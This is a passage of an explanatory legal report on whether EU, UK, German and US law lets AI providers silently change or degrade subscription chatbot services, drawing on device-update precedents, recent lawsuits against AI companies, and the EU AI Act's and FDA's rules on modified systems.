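### Clauses that let a provider change anything

The Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 applies to the clause in which a provider reserves the right to make changes. A standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment, and an unfair term does not bind the consumer. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including one that lets a supplier unilaterally alter the characteristics of a product or service without a valid reason. The list is only indicative, so a court still has to assess the particular clause.

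A court may well strike out a clause such as "we may change or remove any feature at any time, for any reason". If it does, the contract no longer allows modifications, and the provider fails the first condition of Article 19.

The 1993 directive exempts plainly worded terms on the main subject of the contract from the fairness test. The provider might claim this exemption by arguing that the clause defines its product as access to whatever model it currently offers. But the EU's Court of Justice refused the exemption in *Invitel* (2012) for a clause on how a telephone company could change its charges. By the same logic, a clause on how a provider may change its service does not describe the service, so the exemption would not cover it.

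In *RWE Vertrieb* (2013), a case about gas prices, the Court of Justice held that a contract must give clear criteria from which consumers can foresee possible changes. If the contract lacks them, telling consumers about an increase in good time and letting them leave cannot in principle make up for the omission. AI providers may find this requirement hard to meet because they often do not know what their next model will do differently. They could still list the kinds of change they expect to make, such as replacing a model when they retire it or adjusting thinking time to demand.

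### Germany's version and the streaming cases

Germany put Article 19 into section 327r of its Civil Code (BGB), with nearly the same conditions. The German text states more clearly that the 30-day period begins when the consumer receives the required information or when the change takes effect, whichever is later. A provider that sends no information therefore cannot easily claim that a subscriber waited too long.

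Germany also regulates standard terms separately from section 327r. Under section 308 of the BGB, a clause that lets the provider change the promised service is valid only if the change is reasonable for the customer, taking the provider's interests into account. A German subscriber can therefore challenge both the clause and the way the provider used it.

German court cases about changes to digital services have mostly involved streaming. In November 2023 the Kammergericht, Berlin's highest civil court, struck down clauses in which Netflix and Spotify reserved the right to raise prices. One problem was that the clauses let the companies pass on higher costs without requiring them to pass on savings. A clause would have a similar fault if it let an AI provider reduce thinking time when chips were scarce but did not require the provider to restore it afterward.

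A case about Amazon's Prime Video is closer to a change in the service itself. From February 2024, Amazon showed advertisements to its German subscribers unless they paid EUR 2.99 more a month. In December 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against Amazon in a suit by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations. It found that Amazon's email about the change had misled customers by implying that the company could impose it unilaterally, when neither its terms nor the law gave it that right. The judgment was open to appeal and rested on unfair competition law, so it is not a full interpretation of Article 19. But it shows that clear advance notice is not enough without a right to make the change. Amazon also could not have relied on the exception for letting customers keep the old version, because keeping it without advertisements cost more.

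There are still few court decisions on Article 19, and none of the prominent ones is about an AI service. Advertisements are also much easier to prove than a decline in an AI service's reasoning, because every subscriber can see them.

### The United Kingdom

The UK had left the EU by the time the Digital Content Directive took effect and never adopted it. The main UK law is the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which has no equivalent of the directive's Article 19. Under section 40, if a trader has reserved the right to modify digital content, the modified content must still be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. The trader may add or improve features if the content continues to match its description. Section 40 doesn't require notice and gives consumers no right to leave because of a modification alone.

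Under section 36, information that a trader gives before the sale about the main characteristics and functionality of digital content becomes part of the contract, and a later change to that information has no effect unless the consumer expressly agrees. A UK provider may therefore need express consent to withdraw a specific model or thinking setting described on its plan page, which is more than Article 19 requires. However, most silent changes in AI services affect qualities that no plan page describes.

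These rules apply to digital content, which the Act defines as data produced and supplied in digital form. A chatbot's answers fit the definition, but the chatbot also resembles a service because the provider does something new each time the user asks. The Act requires services to be performed with reasonable care and skill, so under the service rules a subscriber who received bad answers because of an undetected bug would have to show that the provider had been careless. Under the digital content rules, unsatisfactory quality would be enough.

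The rules on digital content probably apply at least to a chatbot's answers. Section 39 covers facilities through which a trader receives digital content from the consumer and sends digital content back, and it applies the quality standards to what the trader sends each time. Online games were an obvious example when Parliament passed the Act, but the description also fits a chatbot well. The Act also allows for mixed contracts, so a court could apply the content rules to the answers and the service rules to things like customer support.

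New legislation is unlikely to settle the question. The UK plans to introduce rules on subscription contracts in January 2027, using the same definition of digital content. Subscription Compass' *Digital subscriptions and apps*, a commercial guide, quotes draft official guidance that leaves traders to work out whether their products meet that definition.

A UK consumer who proves that digital content is faulty can ask for a repair or replacement and then for a price reduction of up to the full amount. Unlike an EU consumer, they have no statutory right to end the contract because the content is of poor quality. The UK digital content rules also generally apply only when the consumer pays money, so people who provide only personal data in exchange have much less protection than in the EU.

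UK law restricts clauses that allow unlimited changes. The Consumer Rights Act keeps the 1993 directive's fairness test and much of its list of potentially unfair terms, including those that let a trader alter digital content or services without a valid reason. UK law imposes no general duty to announce a change, so a subscriber's best argument against a silent one may be that the provider had no valid right to make it.

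### Would the Digital Fairness Act change this?

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, 2026, would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 and replace it with a new EU regulation. It would not amend Article 8 or Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive, and it would leave the Unfair Contract Terms Directive in place. A companion directive would amend the EU's laws on consumer rights, such as information before a sale, and on privacy in electronic communications.

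Under the proposal, a company would have to remind consumers before a free trial turned into a paid contract and obtain their active acceptance (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription*). The proposal's later articles cover reminders about automatic renewals and ways to end a contract. These rules could make it easier for a subscriber to leave after noticing that a chatbot had become worse, but the provider would not have to disclose the decline.

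The part on misleading practices is more relevant. The 2005 directive already prohibits misleading omissions before, during and after a sale, and Italian and French authorities have used national versions of it to penalize phone makers over updates. The test is whether an omission is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would expressly count continuing to use a service as such a decision.

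This suits silent changes, which seldom prompt a new purchase but may keep subscribers with a service they would otherwise have left. It would also help free users, who make no decision about payment. Sibony and colleagues describe it as clarifying how the existing law had come to be read, so a consumer organization could try the argument today. The organization would still have to show that the missing information was material, and information about a three-point decline might not be.

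The proposal would also prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive consumers, plausibly including a menu that displays one model's name while another model answers. Enforcement would become a far greater threat to a large AI provider than refunds of EUR 40, because the Commission could itself pursue certain widespread infringements and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

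None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the Act entered into force. Until then, Article 19 remains the EU's most direct rule on silent changes to consumer services. The EU's AI Act is a separate law with different aims.

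## What have courts and regulators decided about updates that made products worse?

No court in the US or Europe appears to have ruled on whether a provider may let an AI model's answers get worse without telling subscribers. The closest precedents involve companies that sold consoles, phones or printers and later sent them software that took something away from the owners.

### Sony and "Other OS"

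Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in 2006 with a feature called "Other OS", which let owners install Linux and use the console as a computer. In January 2010 the hacker George Hotz announced that he had broken the console's security using that feature. On March 28 Sony announced that an update due on April 1 would remove Other OS for security reasons. Owners who refused the update would lose access to online play, the PlayStation Network, and any new games and films that needed the new software.

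Sony had told owners what they would lose, but only four days ahead. Some of them sued in federal court in California, arguing that Sony had sold them a console with both Other OS and network access and then made them give one up. Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed the case in December 2011. He thought their frustration was understandable but found no promise that they could keep both features for as long as they owned the console. Sony's software license also warned that updates might cause some loss of functionality.

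In 2014 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the warranty claims but revived claims under California consumer law about how Sony had advertised the console. Sony settled in 2018 for $3.75 million, with up to $65 for each eligible owner. No court ruled on whether removing the feature was unlawful.

One British buyer got more money within weeks by complaining to Amazon, which had sold him the console, that it no longer matched its description as European consumer law required. Amazon refunded £84, about a fifth of the price. The refund was a retailer's decision and set no legal precedent, but it shows that a claim is much simpler when the buyer only has to compare the product with its description.

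### Apple's slowed iPhones

A phone can shut down if its old battery cannot supply enough power when the processor is working hardest. In January 2017 Apple released iOS 10.2.1, which prevented many of these shutdowns on the iPhone 6, 6s and SE by slowing the processor at such moments. The original release notes mentioned only bug fixes and security. In February Apple announced that shutdowns had fallen sharply but did not mention the slowing. An update in December extended the measure to the iPhone 7. Both updates were named, dated releases, but Apple introduced the slowdown without telling users.

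The iPhone slowdown came to light on December 18, 2017, when John Poole of Primate Labs, which makes the speed test Geekbench, published charts of users' scores. On older software, most iPhone 6s scores clustered around one value. After the updates, more clusters appeared at lower scores. Apple confirmed the slowdown two days later. It then apologized for how it had communicated, cut the price of a new battery from $79 to $29, and in 2018 added a way for owners to check their battery and turn off the slowdown.

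American owners brought dozens of lawsuits against Apple, which the courts combined in California. One claim relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking that also forbids damaging a computer without authorization. Apple replied that owners had chosen to install the updates. Judge Edward Davila let part of the claim go ahead in 2018, reasoning that owners could not have authorized damage nobody had told them about.

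Apple settled in 2020 without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to pay between $310 million and $500 million, depending on the number of claims. Owners were supposed to get $25 a phone, but so few applied that each received about $92. Payments went out in January 2024, seven years after the first update. In November 2020 Apple also agreed to pay $113 million to more than 30 states that had accused it of concealing the slowdown, and to publish clear information about batteries and performance.

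In France, a campaign group accused Apple of planned obsolescence, or deliberately shortening a product's life to sell replacements, which has been a crime there since 2015. The case ended in February 2020 on a narrower charge, misleading omission, and Apple agreed to pay €25 million for not telling owners that the updates could slow their phones. The French consumer authority noted that owners could not go back to the earlier software, so many had to buy a new battery or a new phone. Apple also had to post a notice about the penalty on its French website for a month.

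### Apple and Samsung in Italy

Italy's competition authority ruled against two phone makers. In October 2018 it fined Apple €10 million, half for the updates and half for telling buyers too little about how batteries age and how to look after them. It found that Apple had pressed iPhone 6 owners to install iOS 10, which was developed for the iPhone 7, without warning them that it would put more demand on the battery. It also found that Apple had then offered iOS 10.2.1 as a remedy without warning them that it could slow the phone.

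The authority fined Samsung €5 million on the same day. From May 2016 Samsung had repeatedly urged owners of the Galaxy Note 4 to install a version of Android it had adapted for the newer Note 7. The new software strained the older hardware and caused serious malfunctions. Samsung did not warn owners of this and charged high prices to repair phones that were out of warranty.

Of the device cases, Samsung's is the closest to an accidental decline in an AI service. Apple had designed its slowdown, but Samsung had no reason to want the malfunctions. The authority objected that both companies had pushed updates their phones could not properly support, had not told owners enough, and had given them no effective way to restore the phones. A company can be liable for this without wanting its product to get worse, but only if it knew about the problem or was in a position to know. An AI provider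 whose own tests had found nothing could argue that neither was true.

### HP's blocked ink cartridges

HP sells printers cheaply and earns much of its money on ink. On September 13, 2016, many of its OfficeJet printers stopped accepting rival cartridges that had worked the day before. HP had installed the blocking feature, which it calls "dynamic security", in an earlier update and set it to take effect that day. Owners saw an error message that the cartridge was damaged. After an outcry, HP apologized for communicating badly and offered software to remove the block.

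Owners sued HP in California, alleging unfair competition, false advertising and unauthorized interference with their printers. Judge Davila let some of the claims proceed. HP then settled for $1.5 million and promised not to reactivate the feature on those models.

HP kept the feature on other printers, and a second suit followed in 2020 over updates to its LaserJet models. In 2025 a court approved a settlement that gave the affected owners no money. HP agreed to let owners of certain models decline updates containing the feature, and it paid the plaintiffs' lawyers $725,000.

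The Italian authority fined HP €10 million in December 2020. It found that HP had not told buyers clearly that its printers would reject rival cartridges. It also found that HP had used the printers' software to secretly record which cartridges people used, and had relied on those records to refuse warranty help.

### Concealment or loss of function?

Regulators penalized these companies mainly for hiding what their software did. Apple still slows iPhones with worn batteries, and HP still sells printers that reject rival ink. Neither the French nor the Italian authority stopped them, and regulators largely accepted both practices once the companies disclosed them. These outcomes suggest that an AI provider is in a better position to lower a default setting if it announces the change.

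Sony is the main counterexample, since it announced the loss and still paid. But the claims that survived the appeal were about what Sony had told people before they bought the console, and an announcement in 2010 could not correct an advertisement from 2006. Removing a function therefore seems to carry the most legal risk when the seller had advertised it, and much less when the seller had never mentioned it.

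The HP cases fit this pattern less neatly. Printer owners had already paid for cartridges that became useless, and a warning on the day of the update would not have given them their money back. A warning before they bought the printer would have helped much more.

License clauses gave the companies only partial protection. Sony's clause made it harder to argue that owners had a right to keep every feature, but it was little help against the charge that Sony's advertising had been misleading, because permission to change a product does not excuse a false description of it. Similarly, in the Apple case, the owners' decision to install the update was not a complete defense, because they had not knowingly agreed to a slower phone.

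All these precedents are weaker than one would expect from the sums involved. The five American matters (one against Sony, two against Apple and two against HP) and the French case all ended in settlements. Only the three Italian decisions found that a company had broken the law, and they all came from one authority. The American judges decided which claims could go ahead, but allowing a claim to go ahead means only that the owners might win if they proved what they alleged.

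### *Pascual v. Anthropic*: full price for a worse service

The lawsuit closest to the problem of declining AI services is about Claude Code. Drecksler (2026), in *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers*, summarizes the complaint, which Isabelo Pascual filed in the federal court for Northern California. Pascual alleges that Anthropic kept charging Pro and Max subscribers full price in the spring of 2026 while giving them less than they had paid for. The proposed class is everyone who bought a subscription directly from Anthropic between March 4, when the company lowered the default reasoning effort, and May 6.

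The complaint says subscribers lost both usage and quality. On March 26 Anthropic began counting use during busy weekday hours more heavily, so subscribers reached the limit on their five-hour sessions sooner. Faults that Anthropic later acknowledged also weakened Claude Code's reasoning and made it lose track of its work. On May 6 Anthropic raised the limits and dropped the peak-hour rule, but according to the suit, it refunded nobody for the weeks before that.

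The caching bug in Claude Code also began on March 26 and used up allowances faster. A subscriber who ran out early that week may have been affected by the deliberate policy, the accidental bug or both. The cause might not matter for a refund, since the subscriber got less either way. But it matters a great deal if the contract allowed Anthropic to adjust its limits, because such a clause would cover the policy much more clearly than the bug.

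Unlike most users who complain about AI services, Pascual does not need to prove from the outside that something went wrong, because Anthropic itself wrote that "this isn't the experience users should expect from Claude Code". But the company reset every subscriber's usage limits on April 23, which it could present as compensation. The reset gave most of a week's allowance to someone who had just used theirs up, almost nothing to someone whose limit was about to renew, and nothing to people who had already canceled.

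These are allegations, and no ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026.

### The Perplexity suit: fewer reports and weaker models

Perplexity sells an AI search service with a feature called Deep Research, which runs many searches and writes a report on the results. On June 17, 2026, two users filed a proposed class action against the company in the same federal court. According to Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026), they allege that Perplexity quietly and sharply reduced access to Deep Research on its $20-a-month Pro plan and, despite promising a premium service, rerouted questions to less capable models without adequate disclosure.

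Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* adds that the alleged cuts came partway through fixed subscription terms. The timing may be the strongest part of the complaint, since customers who have paid in advance cannot easily leave. A company has some trouble claiming it used its discretion in good faith if it attracts buyers with a generous allowance, takes a year's payment and then cuts the allowance.

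The two allegations would need different evidence. A subscriber can count how many reports the plan allows and compare the number with an old screenshot. Rerouting is much harder to see from outside, but Perplexity presumably has records of which model answered each question. If the case gets past the early motions, the plaintiffs can demand those records in discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant evidence. Rerouting could then be easier to prove than a general decline in quality, because the plaintiffs would only need to show that a different model had answered.

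A court had not been reported as ruling on either allegation by early December.

### *Kahn v. Anthropic*: how much is "20x more usage"?

The only one of the three suits with a reported ruling is about the amount of usage subscribers were promised. Anthropic sold its Max plans for $100 and $200 a month, promising "5x or 20x more usage" than the Pro plan, which costs $17 to $20. Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, D.C., sued in June 2026, and a second subscriber, Solomon Smith, later joined him.

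The multiples were true for each five-hour session, but Anthropic did not raise its weekly limits in proportion. *Class Action Complaint* (Kahn, 2026) quotes emails that Anthropic sent in July 2025 to announce the weekly limits. Most Pro users could expect 40 to 80 hours a week with Sonnet 4, compared with 140 to 280 hours on the $100 plan (3.5 times as much) and 240 to 480 hours on the $200 plan (6 times as much). Each group received only its own numbers, so a subscriber could not have made this comparison alone.

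A subscriber who has 20 times the Pro plan's session allowance but only six times its weekly allowance, and who uses every session fully, reaches the weekly limit after 30% as many sessions as a Pro subscriber (6 ÷ 20). Kahn alleges that one full session used 15% of his weekly allowance, so he would have reached the limit during his seventh session. He also disputes a label on the $200 plan that advertised a 50% saving. He calculates that an hour of Sonnet 4 cost slightly more on that plan than on the $100 plan.

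Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that its plans clearly referred to use per session and that only "impermissible leaps" could lead to another reading, according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026). It also denied promising fixed usage rates, according to the headline of Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. Anthropic had a fair point that the weekly limits weren't secret, since it had announced them publicly in 2025, as The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max* notes.

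On November 6, 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found Anthropic's advertising for Claude Max "plausibly misleading" (*Order on Motion to Dismiss*). The test was whether a significant portion of consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. Subscribers pay by the month, so they could reasonably expect 20 times as much use per month. Anthropic pointed to its explanation that the multiples applied per session, but the judge replied that this explanation was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*).

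The ruling divided the claims as follows:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | Goes ahead |
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead |
| California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act | Goes ahead for Smith, dismissed for Kahn |
| California's unfair competition and false advertising laws | Dismissed |
| Unfairly tightening usage limits during billing periods | Dismissed |

The plaintiffs may amend the dismissed claims. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the court has not found that Anthropic misled anyone. Tse noted that courts rarely dismiss such claims so early. The court has not certified a class, so the plaintiffs do not yet represent other subscribers.

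Two of Tse's smaller rulings could matter to later suits about quality. He rejected Anthropic's argument that a Max subscription was neither a "good" nor a "service" under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act. Accepting it would have made that law useless to AI subscribers. But he agreed that Kahn had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. Many of the heaviest users of coding agents will have the same difficulty, since they are programmers who use them at work.

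*Kahn* differs from the other two suits because the plaintiffs' main complaint is that the plans never provided what the sales page promised, not that the plans changed. They also complained that Anthropic tightened limits during a paid period, but that part failed. It was probably the claim for breach of the duty of good faith, which cannot forbid what a contract expressly permits. Anthropic's pricing page stated that "price and plans are subject to change at Anthropic's discretion". If the judge relied on such wording, it helped Anthropic about as much as Sony's license helped Sony, which was against the complaint that the company had changed something but not against the complaint that it had described the product wrongly.

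The dismissal is a warning for Pascual and the Perplexity plaintiffs, whose suits depend much more on changes made after the sale. It may be less serious for people who paid for a fixed term, and the Perplexity plaintiffs also say the company had promised a particular level of service.

### Why the AI suits are harder to win

iPhone and printer owners could complain that a company had damaged their property, but an AI subscriber owns nothing that the provider could damage. When OpenAI cuts a model's thinking time, it changes software on its own computers, so a claim under a hacking law would make little sense. That leaves subscribers with contract and consumer law. They also have less to lose, because canceling a $20 plan is much easier than replacing a $700 phone. Unlike PlayStation owners, however, they usually can't refuse the update.

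The device owners also had simpler facts to prove. They could show directly that a console no longer started Linux or that a printer rejected a cartridge. The iPhone slowdown was subtler, but it still showed up as a lower score in a test that anyone could repeat. An AI model's answers vary, so it takes thousands of trials to establish a small decline. Defendants can also offer innocent explanations for the complaints. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions one, that people had become used to a tool that once felt magical and had begun to notice its flaws. That could explain vague dissatisfaction, but not a drop in scores on fixed tasks.

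Proving that a service declined does not show how much each subscriber lost. Anthropic found that its four-day limit on the length of Claude Code's answers caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. If the value of a $20 monthly subscription fell by the same proportion for those four days, each subscriber lost about eight cents ($20 × 4/30 × 0.03). The loss could be far larger for someone whose project went wrong because of a bad answer, but that person would have to show that the model would have answered correctly without the limit.

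Differences between users also make a class action harder, because a class seeking damages generally has to show that common questions outweigh individual ones. In *Kahn*, every buyer saw much the same promise, and one calculation applies to each plan. In *Pascual*, some subscribers would have escaped the first two faults because of their settings and habits, while others had both. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the plaintiffs' method of calculating damages must also match their theory of what the defendant did wrong. Anthropic could object that a flat refund for everyone, though simple, would pay many people who had lost nothing.

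One answer is to measure the loss at the time of sale. Plaintiffs in false advertising cases often use surveys to estimate how much less buyers would have paid if they had known the truth, which produces a similar figure for every buyer. This works well for a promise such as "20x more usage", but less well for a fault that began months after most people subscribed, because the provider had nothing to disclose when they paid. It could still work for each monthly renewal after the provider knew of the problem.

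An arbitration clause can end a class action before a court considers these questions. Since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), companies have generally been able to require customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator, which hardly anyone would do for a few dollars. Anthropic's consumer terms, which Kahn quotes, instead send disputes to the courts in San Francisco. This is one reason two of the three suits could be filed as class actions without a fight over where they belonged. Perplexity's terms may contain an arbitration clause. The law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow is investigating arbitration claims for Perplexity account holders in a separate privacy matter, which suggests that the clause exists but does not prove it.

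Arbitration clauses do not bind regulators, who also do not have to prove what each customer lost. The Italian authority, for example, could fine Samsung without calculating any one owner's loss. If an AI provider's answers got worse, subscribers would struggle to prove their case, but a regulator with the power to demand the provider's internal tests and routing records could bring one. No regulator is known to have done so yet.

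## Do AI-specific laws require notice when a deployed system changes?

EU consumer law covers chatbots as digital services, whether or not they use AI. Laws written specifically for AI are meant to prevent discrimination, injuries and catastrophes. When they require a company to report a change, it must mostly tell regulators and other businesses.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The strictest part of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems. These include systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, and those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, so it doesn't normally need this assessment.

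Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a system, even if only the current customer will keep using it. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

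It is unclear how much a change must affect compliance for the rule to apply. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, sets a low threshold by covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the think tank CERRE, suggests asking whether the change significantly affects performance, bias or robustness, or creates new risks. It lists revised system prompts and reconfigured output filters among the changes that could do so, so the rule can apply to every layer of a service.

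In one of CERRE's examples, a personnel department uses a vendor's settings page to lower the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted. The code and training data stay the same, but the system now selects different people. CERRE treats this as a borderline case. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on where the boundary lies.

### Changes planned in advance

A provider can change a system without a new assessment if it planned the change in the initial assessment and the system stays within the limits the provider set. In the initial assessment, the provider describes the changes it expects to make and how they may affect performance, and shows that the system would still meet the requirements. Article 43(4) states this exemption for systems that continue to learn after release, but the definition of substantial modification excludes any change that the provider planned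 in the initial assessment.

The exemption gives providers a reason to plan broadly. A plan that allows accuracy to vary between 80% and 95% takes more work to justify initially than one that allows 90% to 95%, but it leaves much more room for later changes. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to list the planned changes, so the deployer (the organization using the system) learns which changes may happen. However, the Act doesn't expressly require notice each time one occurs.

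Ferrario and Hatherley see this as a gap. Retraining may make a diagnostic system better overall but worse for one group of patients. If the result stays within the plan, nobody has to reassess the system, even though clinicians should now rely on it differently.

The Act deals better with a decline that is accidental or unexplained. Providers must monitor a high-risk system for as long as it is in use. If they find that it no longer meets the requirements, whatever the cause, Article 20 obliges them to correct, disable or withdraw it and to inform deployers. But a noticeable decline does not trigger this duty if the system still meets the requirements.

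None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed purposes and to August 2, 2028, for regulated products. A system already on the market by then is covered only if it later undergoes "significant changes in \[its\] designs", which the Act's preamble equates with substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change.

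### Documentation for general-purpose models

Separate rules have applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Article 53 requires their providers to keep two sets of documents up to date. The first describes how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The provider must give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The second is for companies that build the model into their own products, and it must help them understand what the model can and cannot do.

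A company that uses OpenAI's models in its own software is therefore entitled to current documentation, but a ChatGPT subscriber, like the rest of the public, gets only a summary of the training data. Even the company may not hear of a change promptly, because Article 53 requires providers to update the documents and make them available but does not expressly require them to alert anyone.

The duty also applies to the model, not to the service around it. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, current rules apply mainly to the weights, while many changes that users notice happen elsewhere. Further training would normally require updating the documents. A new system prompt in ChatGPT probably would not, because the prompt is part of OpenAI's product and the model stays the same.

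High-risk systems have an assessed baseline, but CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually lack one because nobody has assessed them for a particular purpose. A regulator deciding whether a chatbot had changed substantially would first have to choose what to compare it with.

### When does a modified model count as new?

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that adapts another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company cannot find out how much computing power the original took, it uses a third of the Act's general thresholds instead.

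Suppose a developer trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

so the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. If another company fine-tunes all of the model's weights on a billion tokens, it uses 6 × 10²⁰ operations, about one part in 3,300 of the threshold. Fine-tuning on that scale can still change a model's answers considerably.

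Changes outside the weights fall far below that computing threshold. Rewriting a system prompt or sending requests to a different model involves no training. A new safety classifier takes some computing power to train, but it is a separate and usually much smaller model.

The threshold also doesn't apply to a provider that changes its own model. The guidelines treat everything the provider does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider has to keep the documentation current but does not have a new model. The Commission probably chose computing power because it is easy to count and gives small companies some certainty about their duties, but the threshold was not meant to measure how much users would notice a change.

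### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Signatories agree to update their documentation when the information in it changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keep earlier versions of the documentation for 10 years. An investigator could therefore reconstruct what a provider had documented about a model in, say, March 2026.

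Providers of the most advanced models must also give the AI Office a report on systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. They must update the report if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of changes that could undermine that case include further training, access to new tools and an increase in the computing power a model uses to answer. If providers make such a change deliberately, they must finish updating the report before releasing the change. Even without such a change, they generally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

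These commitments cover more than changes to a model's weights, but they apply to changes that could make the model more dangerous, whereas most complaints about silent changes are about models that have become less useful. The Code mentions an increase in computing power, but OpenAI reduced thinking time in January 2026 and Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort in March. Neither reduction would normally undermine a case that the model was safe. When the Code does require a new report, the AI Office receives it, and the public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

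### "Substantially modified" models in California and New York

Two American states require public reports. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train "frontier models" with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

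New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same trigger in almost the same words. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scope as identical except for a few additional qualifiers in New York's.

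Neither law defines "substantially modified". Instead, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. Both laws count the computing power used for fine-tuning and other material modifications, but only to determine whether a model is large enough to be covered.

A large developer therefore writes its own test. New York can penalize a developer that fails to follow its test, with up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the framework covers catastrophic risk, which both laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could reasonably write a test that ignores ordinary declines in quality. Only the state attorney general can seek New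 York's penalties, and subscribers have no right to sue under the Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only host other developers' models are exempt. This exempts hosts of open-weight models, on which Chauvin and colleagues found most of their suspected changes.

The reports would be of limited use to someone whose chatbot had become worse, because neither law requires a description of what changed. The reports must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

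California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to document their training data, defines a "substantial modification" as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance. That definition fits silent changes well, but a developer that changes only a prompt has no new training data to disclose.

### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the problem of changing software earlier. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change to a device usually needs the FDA to review it again, which is impractical for software that improves through frequent retraining. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI devices divides the plan into three parts:

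1. The manufacturer describes each change it intends to make.
2. It sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, including the results that the new version must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes combined.

For example, the maker of software that detects irregular heartbeats might plan to retrain it for new sensors and promise that it will detect at least 92% of cases. Under that plan, the maker can release the retrained version without another review if it detects 93%, but cannot release it if it detects 91%.

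The FDA also recommends that a device's labeling say that the plan exists, so that users know the software may change. After an update, the manufacturer should revise the labeling to describe what changed and how the device now performs. The 2022 law also lets the FDA require notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The user is often a clinician, so the patient may not be told about a change.

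The EU's exemption for planned changes closely resembles the FDA plan, but the FDA is stricter about how the manufacturer tests each update. The FDA plan is practical because a medical device has a narrow purpose and a measurable result. A provider could hardly list in advance everything that a general chatbot's next update might change.

### Vehicles: telling the driver before the update

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, covers software updates to vehicles. It applies in the EU, Japan and other countries that have adopted it, but not in the United States. The manufacturer must first show an approval authority that it has a reliable system for managing updates. For each update, it then has to:

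1. Identify the software versions and the vehicles that will receive the update.
2. Check whether the update affects other systems in the vehicle.
3. Record whether it affects anything that the authority approved, or changes what the vehicle could do when its owner registered it.
4. Obtain a new or extended approval if the update requires one.

Before an over-the-air update is installed, the manufacturer must tell the vehicle user the purpose of the update, any changes to the vehicle's functions, how long the installation will take and which functions will be unavailable during it. Afterward, the manufacturer must tell the user whether the update succeeded and what it changed. If the installation fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or to a safe state.

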